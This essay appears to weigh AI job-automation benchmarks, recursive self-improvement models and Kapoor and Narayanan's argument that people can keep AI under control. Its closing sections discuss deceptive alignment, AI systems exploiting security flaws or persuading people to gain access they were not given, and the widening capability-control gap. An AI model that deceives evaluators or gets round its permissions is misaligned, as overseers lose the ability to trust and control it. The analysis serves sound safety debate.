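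Narayanan's talk gives another answer, that most tasks aren't like chess, where a computer wins because people can calculate only so far ahead. Writing may leave little room for superhuman performance, and medical research is held back by missing knowledge. People could also keep the work of specifying and supervising what AI does, even if machines were better at it, because a society may want a person to answer for the result. But voters, courts and employers would have to choose this, and cheaper competitors would put pressure on them to abandon it.

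Even a perfect AI remote worker could not do a large part of the economy's work. *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020) estimated that 37% of American jobs could be done entirely from home, and that these jobs accounted for 46% of wages. If machines did that 46% a hundred times faster and everything else stayed the same, the speed-up formula gives a rough estimate of an 84% increase in output. That gain would add about 6% a year to growth if it were spread over ten years, which would be a shock, but only about 1.5% a year if it were spread over forty. A drop-in remote worker would be economically important at either speed, but only the speed would determine whether people experienced it as a milestone.

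### AI systems at paid jobs

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how close AI systems are to doing complete jobs, using 240 projects that professionals had already completed, mostly from the freelance platform Upwork. The projects range from product design and architecture to data analysis and video. They took the professionals 28.9 hours on average and had a median price of $200. An AI system receives the client's brief and files, and trained evaluators compare its work with the professional's. A project counts as automated only if a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good.

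| Date | Best system | Share of projects automated | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The Center for AI Safety, which runs the index with the data company Scale AI, says that the best score has been doubling every three months and that AI may soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news report, points out that this is a prediction and that a score can't double past 100%. Near the top of the scale, the odds of success (successes divided by failures) are a better guide. They rose about 27-fold in just over a year. At that rate, the best system would reach 90% in another nine or ten months and 99% about nine months later. This forecast is based on only two or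 three strong models, but it shows why the last tasks could take as long as the half before them.

Changes in the test account for part of the rise. The first systems had a budget of at most $30 per project, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July, Fable 5 had up to $150, 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent that criticised its work until it improved. This extra support is fair when measuring what a system can do, but it makes the system less like a recruit who needs no special arrangements.

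The same report gives an example of why evaluation is hard to skip. One brief asked for an architectural floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 produced a convincing picture with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and malformed, so a client who looked only at the picture would have been fooled. An automatic judge built for the study rated GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, while human evaluators had accepted 6.25% of its work. If AI can't reliably check AI's work, people have to, and their checking limits the speed-up.

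The cost of checking also helps determine when an imperfect system becomes worth using. Suppose a client tries AI first, pays $30 for the attempt, spends $20 worth of time checking it, and hires a freelancer if it fails. On a $200 project, the client saves money if AI succeeds more than 25% of the time. On a $633 project, the average in the index, an 8% success rate is enough. The best system would have met neither threshold in October 2025, only the 8% threshold in July 2026, and both by November. Clients would therefore switch at different times, even with access to the same system.

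Mazeika and colleagues left a good deal of remote work out of the index, including projects that need conversations with clients and work whose results take a long time to appear. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the index and two similar tests for the research group Epoch AI, and concluded that the tasks were too self-contained for high scores to imply the automation of whole professions. The tasks come with a clear brief and the right files, but turning a client's problem into that brief and gathering the files may be half the job.

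Epoch then tried to automate its own staff. In the test, six models attempted 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff judged the results by the standards they apply to human colleagues. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested newer models, and none of the six met the standard for an employee. These included Fable 5.2, which led the freelance index with 99 projects good enough for a client. The test covered only a few tasks at one small organisation, so its results can't be generalised to other employers, but it comes closer to Aschenbrenner's idea than any test of separate projects.

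Partial success is also less useful than it seems. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* reports that the leading model earned 77.4% with partial credit on a test of 122 long professional tasks but finished only 45.9% of them. Somebody else would have to complete the partly finished tasks. Costs are falling faster than that gap is closing. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its newest model beat Fable 5.2 on partial credit at about 5% of the cost per task, although the two scores cover slightly different sets of tasks.

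### Reliability

Employers need to know how reliably a system works as well as what it can do at its best. *Towards a science of AI agent reliability*, a paper by Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues announced in AI as Normal Technology in February 2026, separates reliability from average success and divides it into four parts. A consistent agent gives the same result when it repeats a task. A robust one copes with small changes in the instructions or its surroundings. A predictable one fails where its user expects it to, and a safe one does limited damage when it fails. The paper reports that recent models had become much more capable but only slightly more reliable.

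On a test of financial analysis with real spreadsheets, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to OpenAI figures reported by IBTimes UK. Its average success rate on a single attempt could be anywhere from 62.5%, if it always failed the other questions, to 92.5%, if it got them right four times out of five. A manager would prefer the low average, even though the high one would look better on a leaderboard, because she could find out which questions the model always fails and give those to somebody else.

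People are unreliable too, and companies use reviews and second signatures to catch their mistakes. Unreliable AI could therefore still replace workers, but reliability matters more in some occupations than in others. An advertising agency can easily discard a bad logo, so an unreliable agent that produces twenty drafts may be useful there. A pharmacist or a structural engineer has to get every case right. This difference is the best support for Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that useful automation will come at very different times in different jobs, and it doesn't depend on any limit to what AI can do.

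### Radiologists after 2016

The most famous failed forecast of whole-job automation was about radiology. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years. In his World Bank talk, Narayanan contrasted this with projections that the profession will grow for decades. He noted that nobody seemed to have identified an ability at which radiologists still beat AI, and concluded that jobs may be more than bundles of tasks.

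The task model can explain part of the failure without his conclusion. Deena Mousa reported in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Works in Progress, 2025) that American hospitals were offering a record number of radiology training places, and that radiologists spend only about a third of their time interpreting images. They also talk to patients and other doctors, supervise examinations and teach. If software did all the interpreting instantly, radiologists would work about 1.5 times as fast, according to the speed-up formula. Faster and cheaper readings may also lead doctors to order more scans, which would keep radiologists busy.

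Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had been talking only about analysing images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. His defence is partly reasonable, because software now helps with many kinds of scan. His advice about training, however, mistakenly generalised from one task to a whole occupation. Licences, lawsuits and rising demand protect radiologists, so their experience can't show what will happen in other occupations. Freelance illustrators, for example, have none of that protection. Radiology does show that passing a technical threshold for a job's most visible task may have little effect on employment ten years later.

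### One event or many

Experts also seem to separate tasks from jobs. In the large survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median researcher expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but expected the full automation of labour only in 2116. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to deployment, since full automation requires economic use as well as capability. But the survey asked respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both questions. If machines could literally do every task, they could also do every occupation, so the 69-year gap probably reflects how respondents reacted to the wording at least as much as a considered theory of slow adoption.

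Test results from different fields suggest that automation will arrive through many events rather than one. Scale Labs found that early successes on the index were mostly in sound effects, logos, report writing and data retrieval. Building plans and 3D models were harder, partly because different views of the same house have to match. On Snorkel AI's other tests, the best scores are 46% for legal work, 28% for manufacturing decisions and 18% for sales administration. Each test's makers chose its difficulty, so the scores can't be compared directly, but no model is near the top in every field.

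The Center for AI Safety found that AI models' success on the index didn't fall as jobs took professionals longer. The models failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, and finished some long ones in minutes. How demanding work is for people therefore doesn't predict the order in which occupations will be automated.

Demand for human work is changing unevenly too. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, reports that demand for freelance work is shifting as AI use grows, and that projects involving AI have larger budgets and more hours. This fits the idea that people move to new tasks, but both companies profit from AI, and some freelancers could have lost work while others got larger budgets. Narayanan expects AI's effect on work to resemble that of the internet, which destroyed some professions and helped most others over a few decades.

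The strongest evidence for a single event is the size of recent improvements in general models. Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, completed 17.9% of the projects on the index, and Fable 5.2 completed 41.3% in November. About 56 of the 240 projects, in several different trades, became feasible within about ten weeks. If general models keep improving in steps of that size, many computer-based occupations could cross their separate thresholds for automation at almost the same time. It is less clear whether employers would then switch together, because the cost of checking, the consequences of a mistake and the law differ between occupations.

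The effect of automation also depends on how much of a job is done on a computer. After testing the new model, Ethan Mollick called it "almost" AGI in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defining AGI as matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He added that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs. In those jobs, even a model that fully met his definition would leave the other tasks as bottlenecks, and the steep gains near full automation would still be some way off.

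AI will probably replace workers fully at different times in different occupations, though it may do so at around the same time in jobs that are done entirely on a computer, where mistakes do little harm and no licence is needed. For those jobs, a reliable drop-in AI worker would be a milestone that companies and governments could reasonably prepare for, but it would not have to be AGI. A system could replace most freelance designers and still be unable to run a meeting. Even a system that met a broad definition of AGI could still need a pharmacist to sign off on prescriptions.

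## AI that speeds up AI research

Automation faces the shortest delays inside the companies that build AI, which can use a new model in their own research almost at once. If it finds a better training method, they can use that method to train the next model. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power spent on running AI for its own coding had grown 100-fold in six months. That share probably started close to zero, but the time American workers as a whole save with AI grew by only about a third in a year. AI research is therefore the strongest candidate for a feedback threshold, past which progress in AI would keep accelerating without further outside help.

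Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, distinguish three ideas that people often confuse. Almost any technology contributes to its own improvement, since engineers design new computers on old ones. AI research becomes automatable once AI working alone can make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at the same cost, although companies might still employ people. Self-sustaining acceleration requires more, because progress has to speed up even if the number of staff and chips stays the same. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues point out that it might not if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough or the machines ran short of something else they needed.

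### How one improvement speeds up the next

Software efficiency measures how much a company gets out of its chips. Cunningham and colleagues note that better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, an early OpenAI system, by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about nine and a half doublings of efficiency.

Let *r* be the number of times efficiency doubles each time a company doubles its research effort. If *r* is 2, each doubling of efficiency needs 1.41 times as much effort as the last to take the same time. Now suppose that AI does all the research. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, which doubles the research effort. The next doubling needs only 1.41 times the effort to take the same time, so it takes 1.41/2, or 0.71, times as long.

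At an *r* of 1, the company needs twice the effort and has twice the effort, so every doubling takes equally long. At 0.5 it needs four times the effort and has only twice, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings, which make software about 1,000 times as efficient, take the following time:

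| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 years |
| 1 | 1 | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 25 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1,023 years |

The threshold is an *r* of 1, but the pace of progress does not jump there. With an *r* of 0.8, the second doubling takes about 14 months, and with an *r* of 1.2 it takes about 11, a difference that a company could easily attribute to luck. Over ten doublings, the difference grows to almost nineteen years. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* derives the same threshold and shows that, above it, efficiency would reach infinity in a finite time. With an *r* of 2, that would take 3.4 years. No real technology becomes infinitely efficient, so progress would speed up until it reached a limit that the model leaves out.

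The calculation holds the number of chips constant, although companies buy more every year, which would speed progress up. It also assumes that *r* stays the same, and that twice as many researchers finish the same work in half the time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If doubling the number of researchers working at once made discoveries arrive only 1.41 times as fast, each doubling of efficiency at an *r* of 2 would take 0.84 times as long as the last instead of 0.71. The threshold would stay at 1, but progress above it would accelerate less sharply.

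The strongest assumption is that AI does all the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* drops it and distinguishes more efficient AI, which does more research on the same chips, from more capable AI, which also reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. If people have to do 10% of the tasks and nothing can stand in for them, even unlimited AI researchers could make research only ten times as fast, as in the speed-up formula for jobs. The feedback can keep going only if AI reduces that 10%.

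If each doubling of AI technology cut the human share by 29%, the ceiling would rise from 10 to about 14, so research effort would grow 1.41-fold per doubling instead of twofold. In this simplified case, progress would accelerate only if *r* were above 2. A company with very efficient AI researchers could therefore still fail to accelerate progress if AI took over the remaining human tasks too slowly.

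### Computing power for experiments

Researchers test AI ideas by training models, which takes chips. A company with a million automated researchers but too few chips would have a long queue of untested ideas. How much this matters depends on how well extra thinking can make up for fewer experiments, for instance by designing them better or choosing small tests well.

The table shows how long each doubling takes compared with the previous one in three cases. In the second case, researchers and computing power matter equally, and doubling the researchers raises research effort by 41%. In the third case, the number of experiments determines the speed of progress, so extra researchers add nothing.

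| *r* | Computing power sets no limit | Both matter equally | Experiments set the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 1 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.83 | 4 |

When both matter equally, the threshold moves from 1 to 2. When experiments set the pace, progress slows however high *r* is, unless ideas become easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider this exception unlikely, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have caused an explosion without AI.

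Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the computing bottleneck by studying how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and computing power from 2014 to 2024. If a company uses much more computing power per researcher when computing becomes cheap relative to wages, one can probably replace the other. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between the two. AI labour could largely make up for scarce computing power if this elasticity is above 1, but not if it is below 1.

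They got opposite answers from two ways of measuring computing resources. Using raw computing power, they estimated 2.58, which would make an explosion driven by software alone possible. Using the number of experiments close to the size of the newest models, which become more expensive as the models grow, they estimated −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that researchers achieve nothing without experiments.

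They cannot tell from their data which of the two is right, because they had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They describe the results of their robustness checks as qualitatively similar. But when they changed how they priced computing power, the higher estimate fell to 0.89, just low enough for a bottleneck to be possible.

They also had no figures for how much computing power most companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, a ratio taken from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing power that year for experiments and only 10% for final training runs, which would make the ratio nine to one instead of one to three. The error would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but such a large disagreement suggests that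 outsiders don't know whether it did.

AI researchers could get around the bottleneck by learning more from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size predicts the full-size result, a company can run a thousand times as many tests. But in Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed advantage of this kind does not move the threshold. AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small tests to move it.

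Better algorithms may also be useful only in bigger training runs. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that past algorithmic progress helped large models more than small ones, a finding that Cunningham and colleagues accept. In the extreme case, a company with a fixed number of chips would gain capability from new algorithms up to a point, then gain nothing more from them until it bought more chips. However, researchers may have developed algorithms for large models because models were growing, and might have found different ones if chips had been scarce.

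### Estimates of *r*

Nobody can measure *r* directly, so researchers infer it from how quickly software has improved and how much effort that took. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated it for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. Their estimates put much of the probability above 1 but also include values below it. They stress that their data on research inputs and results are very imperfect, and therefore call for experiments.

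Some forecasts rely on even weaker data. A reader of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, objected that half the inputs to one of its estimates were guesses by five employees of AI companies. The reader worried that the formal presentation would make such estimates look like evidence.

A simpler method compares two growth rates. If efficiency and research effort both triple every year, *r* is 1. Cunningham and colleagues use these figures, since staff numbers and chips have each grown roughly threefold a year, but they also list other estimates of efficiency growth. Assuming that research effort triples in every case, those estimates imply very different values:

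| Estimate of yearly growth in efficiency | Factor | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues (2025), small models | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Gundlach and colleagues (2025), largest models | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3 | 1.0 |
| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | 3.5 | 1.1 |
| Ho (2026) | 10 | 2.1 |

The estimates differ partly because the lowest three cover only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, while the other two cover every stage. The method also assumes that growth has been steady, which would be false if AI were already speeding up research. An *r* of 0.4 would make the feedback die out and 2.1 would make it explosive, so it is unclear from past data which side of the threshold AI research is on.

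In fields from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has needed more and more researchers, which is a reason to expect low returns to research effort in AI too. For software and AI, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) is among the studies estimating that past discoveries do not make new ones easier fast enough to sustain acceleration by themselves. An explosion would therefore depend on AI adding to the research effort, and how much it adds is the hardest quantity to measure.

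### What the companies report

Most evidence on how much AI contributes to AI research comes from companies that sell AI. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The company used its own models to make these estimates, and people still supervised the work.

The share of work AI does is also a poor measure of how much it speeds up the work. If Claude had done its 26% instantly and the rest had taken as long as before, the work would have gone about 1.35 times as fast. The actual speedup may have been larger, since AI also helps with work that people lead, or smaller if supervising AI took much of their time.

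In the same month, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI used the term for a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI is aiming for a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

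Cunningham and colleagues also collected figures from Anthropic, where engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code are an unreliable measure of progress, as the study of developers who wrote far more code but released only slightly more software showed. In a comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview made better choices than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

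In tests, AI models usually beat people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, such as making a program run faster, where a computer can score every attempt. The same models fail most complex debugging problems. Cunningham and colleagues add that benchmark problems differ from those researchers face when they train a real model.

### Agents and unpublished research questions

Kapoor and Narayanan took part in one of the few tests that AI companies did not run. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when new data no longer resemble a model's training data. The agents could not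 look up the answers because neither paper was public.

Each question went to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, which had six days, $3,000 of model credit and additional chips for experiments to produce a publishable paper. The original researchers then graded the two papers as conference reviewers would, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The organisers intervened only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for a clearer text. Beforehand, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this had expected errors the agents could not resolve.

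The agents' main weakness was judgement. Both began with reasonable hypotheses, similar to the researchers' own first ideas, and abandoned them after small, inconclusive tests. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later criticised. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, but the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the research design. Both agents left more than half of their credit unspent.

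Kirgis and colleagues describe their evidence as early. It comes from five runs on two questions, and two of the runs were pilots. The graders had answered the same questions themselves and knew that AI had written the papers. The organisers repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its own agent software to check whether the software around the original model had caused the failures, and they saw nearly all the same ones. They had not yet tested newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. The best score on the freelance index more than doubled between July and November 2026, so a result from that summer may already be out of date.

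The more important uncertainty is how much AI progress depends on this kind of research. Agents have outperformed experts at improving a known score, such as the speed of training a small model. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much work at leading companies consists of such tasks. If most of it does, their test is weak evidence about the feedback. If progress depends on choosing good questions and recognising failed approaches, people still do an essential part of the work, which would limit the speed of the whole.

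### Whether the feedback sustains itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues did a rough check using the available estimates. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Judging from past models, one extra point on the index takes about 15% more software efficiency. If *r* is 1, a company needs about 15% more research effort for each extra point to keep improving at the same pace. The acceleration would therefore sustain itself if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive.

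Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, which is about 9% per point when compounded over 16 points. To reach the 15% threshold, their productivity would have had to rise about ninefold.

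Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, since it comes from a survey of Anthropic's own staff. In a METR survey, technical workers reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which would be only about 2% to 4% per point. Even an accurate figure for engineers would overstate the effect on research, because research also depends on computing power.

However, the answer depends on *r*. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the highest estimate, *r* is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point. AI companies would then be past the threshold according to the fourfold figure, but below it according to the METR survey. So the calculation supports the conclusion that AI progress was not sustaining its own acceleration by mid-2026, but only because the most optimistic estimates of both quantities are unlikely to be right together.

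The gain per point is probably also growing. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computing power, which combines chips and software, would triple in speed by 2029. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, gave a median of 8%.

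Even a feedback loop that passed the threshold might not stay above it. Suppose training a model costs 100, and AI can reduce only the half of that cost that comes from work that is easy to check. If AI makes that half 100 times cheaper, the total falls to 50.5, so overall efficiency not quite doubles. Some components also have a natural limit. One that already works at 50% of its maximum efficiency can improve only by a factor of two. Cunningham and colleagues expect temporary growth spurts of this kind. A spurt could still matter a great deal, because twofold or tenfold progress within a few months would leave people little time to respond.

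### Kapoor and Narayanan's answer

In their AI Snake Oil essay, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI already automates a significant portion of AI research. They argue that even with unlimited progress in AI methods, product development and adoption would still move at human speed, because better design cannot remove limits outside the system.

Cunningham and colleagues model a version of this possibility, separating the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output. Only the narrow ones feed back into research, so progress in algorithms could accelerate while the economy grew much as before. They expect this narrow acceleration to come sooner than a broad one, with fast progress in mathematics and programming and slow progress in messier fields. That would fit Kapoor and Narayanan's economic argument well, but their argument about human speed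 is weaker when applied to AI companies.

Kapoor and Narayanan also expect bottlenecks within research, such as computing power, data and researchers crowding around popular ideas. The evidence on the computing bottleneck is inconclusive, since Whitfill and Wu reached two different answers. The evidence on data is divided too. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues that most progress in algorithms has really been progress in data, while Ho and colleagues found that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data. AI might also help produce some of the data needed for later training.

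Kirgis and colleagues' test slightly supports the worry about crowding. The agents' first ideas resembled those of the human researchers, and the agents soon gave up the most ambitious ones. A million copies of such an agent might all investigate the same few questions.

Some bottlenecks are political. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Such restrictions would matter less if better software could drive AI progress without more chips.

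The companies' own figures show a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months, which is hard to reconcile with Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction of gradual automation. But even gradual automation could take AI research past the threshold with almost no sign of it at first, as the table of doublings illustrates.

They have allowed from the start that recursive self-improvement might be an exception to their framework. This is a substantial concession, because the companies say they are trying to bring it about, and a reader who thinks the companies will soon succeed has little reason to accept the rest of the argument.

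Kapoor and Narayanan call for early warning systems for this reason. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that a system tracking only the pace of progress would raise some alarms too late and others falsely, because AI research can become self-amplifying before anyone sees it accelerate and can also advance rapidly without being self-amplifying. The paper suggests measuring how strongly AI feeds back into research, how well improvements carry over to the next system, how long each development cycle lasts and how quickly further progress becomes harder.

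Outsiders cannot measure most of this today. For example, they have almost no figures on how much companies spend on running AI for research, which is one of the quantities the threshold depends on. Cunningham and colleagues list figures that companies could publish without revealing their methods, including what they spend on staff, experiments and running AI for research. Companies could also randomly give some teams extra researchers and others extra chips to see which helps more. That would be expensive, so they could instead ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the chips or both.

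### A specific threshold that might need general ability

Kapoor and Narayanan treat recursive self-improvement as separate from AGI because no common definition of AGI captures it. Models of self-improvement support this separation. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, the shift to self-amplifying progress depends on how research is organised and "need not occur at any particular level of model capability". A company with better researchers might progress faster without getting any closer to that shift.

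A system could therefore pass the threshold without being AGI. It would have to be very good at finding and testing better algorithms, but might still be unable to run a meeting or plan a holiday. A system could also meet a broad definition of AGI while its makers waited months for enough chips to test its ideas. An outsider could not tell from a company's announcement that it had built AGI what *r* was or whether experiments were the bottleneck.

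The best argument for a closer connection between general ability and self-improvement comes from Kirgis and colleagues' test. The agents could not judge whether a problem was solved, drop a failing plan or pace their work, and most demanding jobs require these abilities too. If lasting acceleration requires open-ended research, an AI that could do all of that research would probably be close to AGI in the demanding sense of matching top people at learning and working on their own. General ability and self-improvement would then arrive at about the same time, although one would not define the other.

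If improving a known score is enough, AI could pass this threshold before it becomes general. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system trying to raise its benchmark results might discover a way for AI to learn new things from very few examples while in use. The advance would quickly spread from AI research to other kinds of work. General ability would then result from passing the threshold, and a government that waited for AGI before acting would act only after the threshold had been passed.

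The threshold may belong to the industry as a whole rather than to a single system. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* finds that when organisations share their improvements, AI research as a whole can become self-amplifying even if no single organisation's research is. Papers, open models and staff who change jobs carry methods from one company to another. A regulator could then test every company's best model, find each below the threshold and still miss that the industry had passed it.

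## Capability, power and harm before release

A company that used AI to speed up its own research could have a very capable system months before anyone outside the company could use it. Many people fear that such a system could escape human control, and they treat AGI as the point after which nobody could stop it. Kapoor and Narayanan deny that any such point exists. Their safety argument is largely separate from their economic one, and they wrote in AI as Normal Technology that a reader could coherently accept either without the other.

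### What a system can do and what people let it do

Kapoor and Narayanan's safety argument relies on distinguishing capability, which belongs to the system, from power, which also depends on the accounts, tools and permissions that people give it. Suppose a company gives one copy of a model a read-only file of its finances and another copy the password to its bank account. Both copies have the same capability, but only the second can spend the money.

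Warnings about AGI often mix up capability and power, according to the AI Snake Oil essay, which cites the definition of "powerful AI" by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as an example. Amodei begins with abilities such as proving unsolved theorems and writing extremely good novels, then adds acting on the internet, giving people directions, ordering materials and directing experiments. A model can prove a theorem without access to outside systems, but it can't order materials until somebody lets it use an account with a supplier. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that people can keep AI as a tool under human oversight at any level of capability. Their reading of Amodei separates capability from power a little too sharply, since directing an experiment takes skill as well as permission.

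The fear of losing control of AI is that growing capability will give AI systems more power and that powerful systems will then act against human interests. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor propose intervening at the first step, from capability to power, because they expect capabilities to keep increasing. People who expect superintelligence doubt that anyone can block that step, so they focus on alignment, which means making a system act as its developers or users intend.

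However, capability can itself be a source of power. A system that is good at finding security flaws may reach computers that nobody gave it access to, and a persuasive one may talk somebody into giving it a password. *AI is not normal technology* contains the related objection that although intelligence alone doesn't make anyone powerful, powerful people hire clever ones, and an AI system could hire people and use other AI systems. The permissions a system is given therefore set an upper limit on its power only if it can't get round them.

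*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines the capability-control gap as the difference between what AI systems can do and the combined ability of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, monitor and interrupt them. A widening gap does not prove that control has failed, because the safeguards may have had a wide margin to begin with. A fairly limited system can also be hard to control if people use it at large scale or connect it to important decisions. This supports Kapoor and Narayanan's view that no general level of capability ends human control by itself. It also means that safeguards adequate for last year's model may not be adequate for this year's.

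Kapoor and Narayanan's conclusion that people will stay in control therefore depends on three further premises. These are that people will keep limiting access, that businesses and regulators will want oversight enough to pay for it, and that oversight will keep working as systems improve.

### Earning access

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI systems to earn access gradually, as new employees do. Long before anyone trusted a system with consequential decisions, it would have to perform reliably in less important ones. They imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They use this example against the thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips takes over the world's resources to do so, arguing that a system that took its instructions so literally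 would fail much earlier tests.

One objection is that people have already given AI access to consequential decisions. *AI is not normal technology* cites the American armed forces, which use AI widely, and the Pentagon's request for unrestricted access to Anthropic's leading model for all lawful purposes. The essay's anonymous examples of people who let AI answer their messages are less serious, but they suggest that many users don't wait for proof of reliability. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis, so they don't defend the premise that people will wait for such proof in the field where the pressure to grant access may be strongest.

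A trial is also useful only if a system's behaviour during the trial predicts its behaviour afterwards. Researchers worry about deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well under evaluation and does harm once it has enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour, but they call it "a mere engineering problem", if an important one. Developers can examine a model's internals, and better AI makes deception possible but also helps them detect it. Their argument about trials is convincing for ordinary faults that appear early, such as taking instructions too literally. It is much weaker for faults that appear only when a system gets a new opportunity, because a trial without that opportunity can't reveal them.

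### Who pays for oversight

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, has the best safety record and leads the market. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped cause these differences. However, Tesla was also aggressive and had not yet suffered similar setbacks when they wrote, and four companies are too few to establish that safety was a cause.

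Narayanan and Kapoor accept that markets alone don't always make companies invest in safety. American steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies neglected safety when the consequences fell on other people, and they stopped competing to cut corners once regulation made them pay for the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that social media differs from transport. A crash damages a carmaker's reputation at once, but researchers still dispute how much harm recommendation algorithms do, and regulators have been slow to act. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

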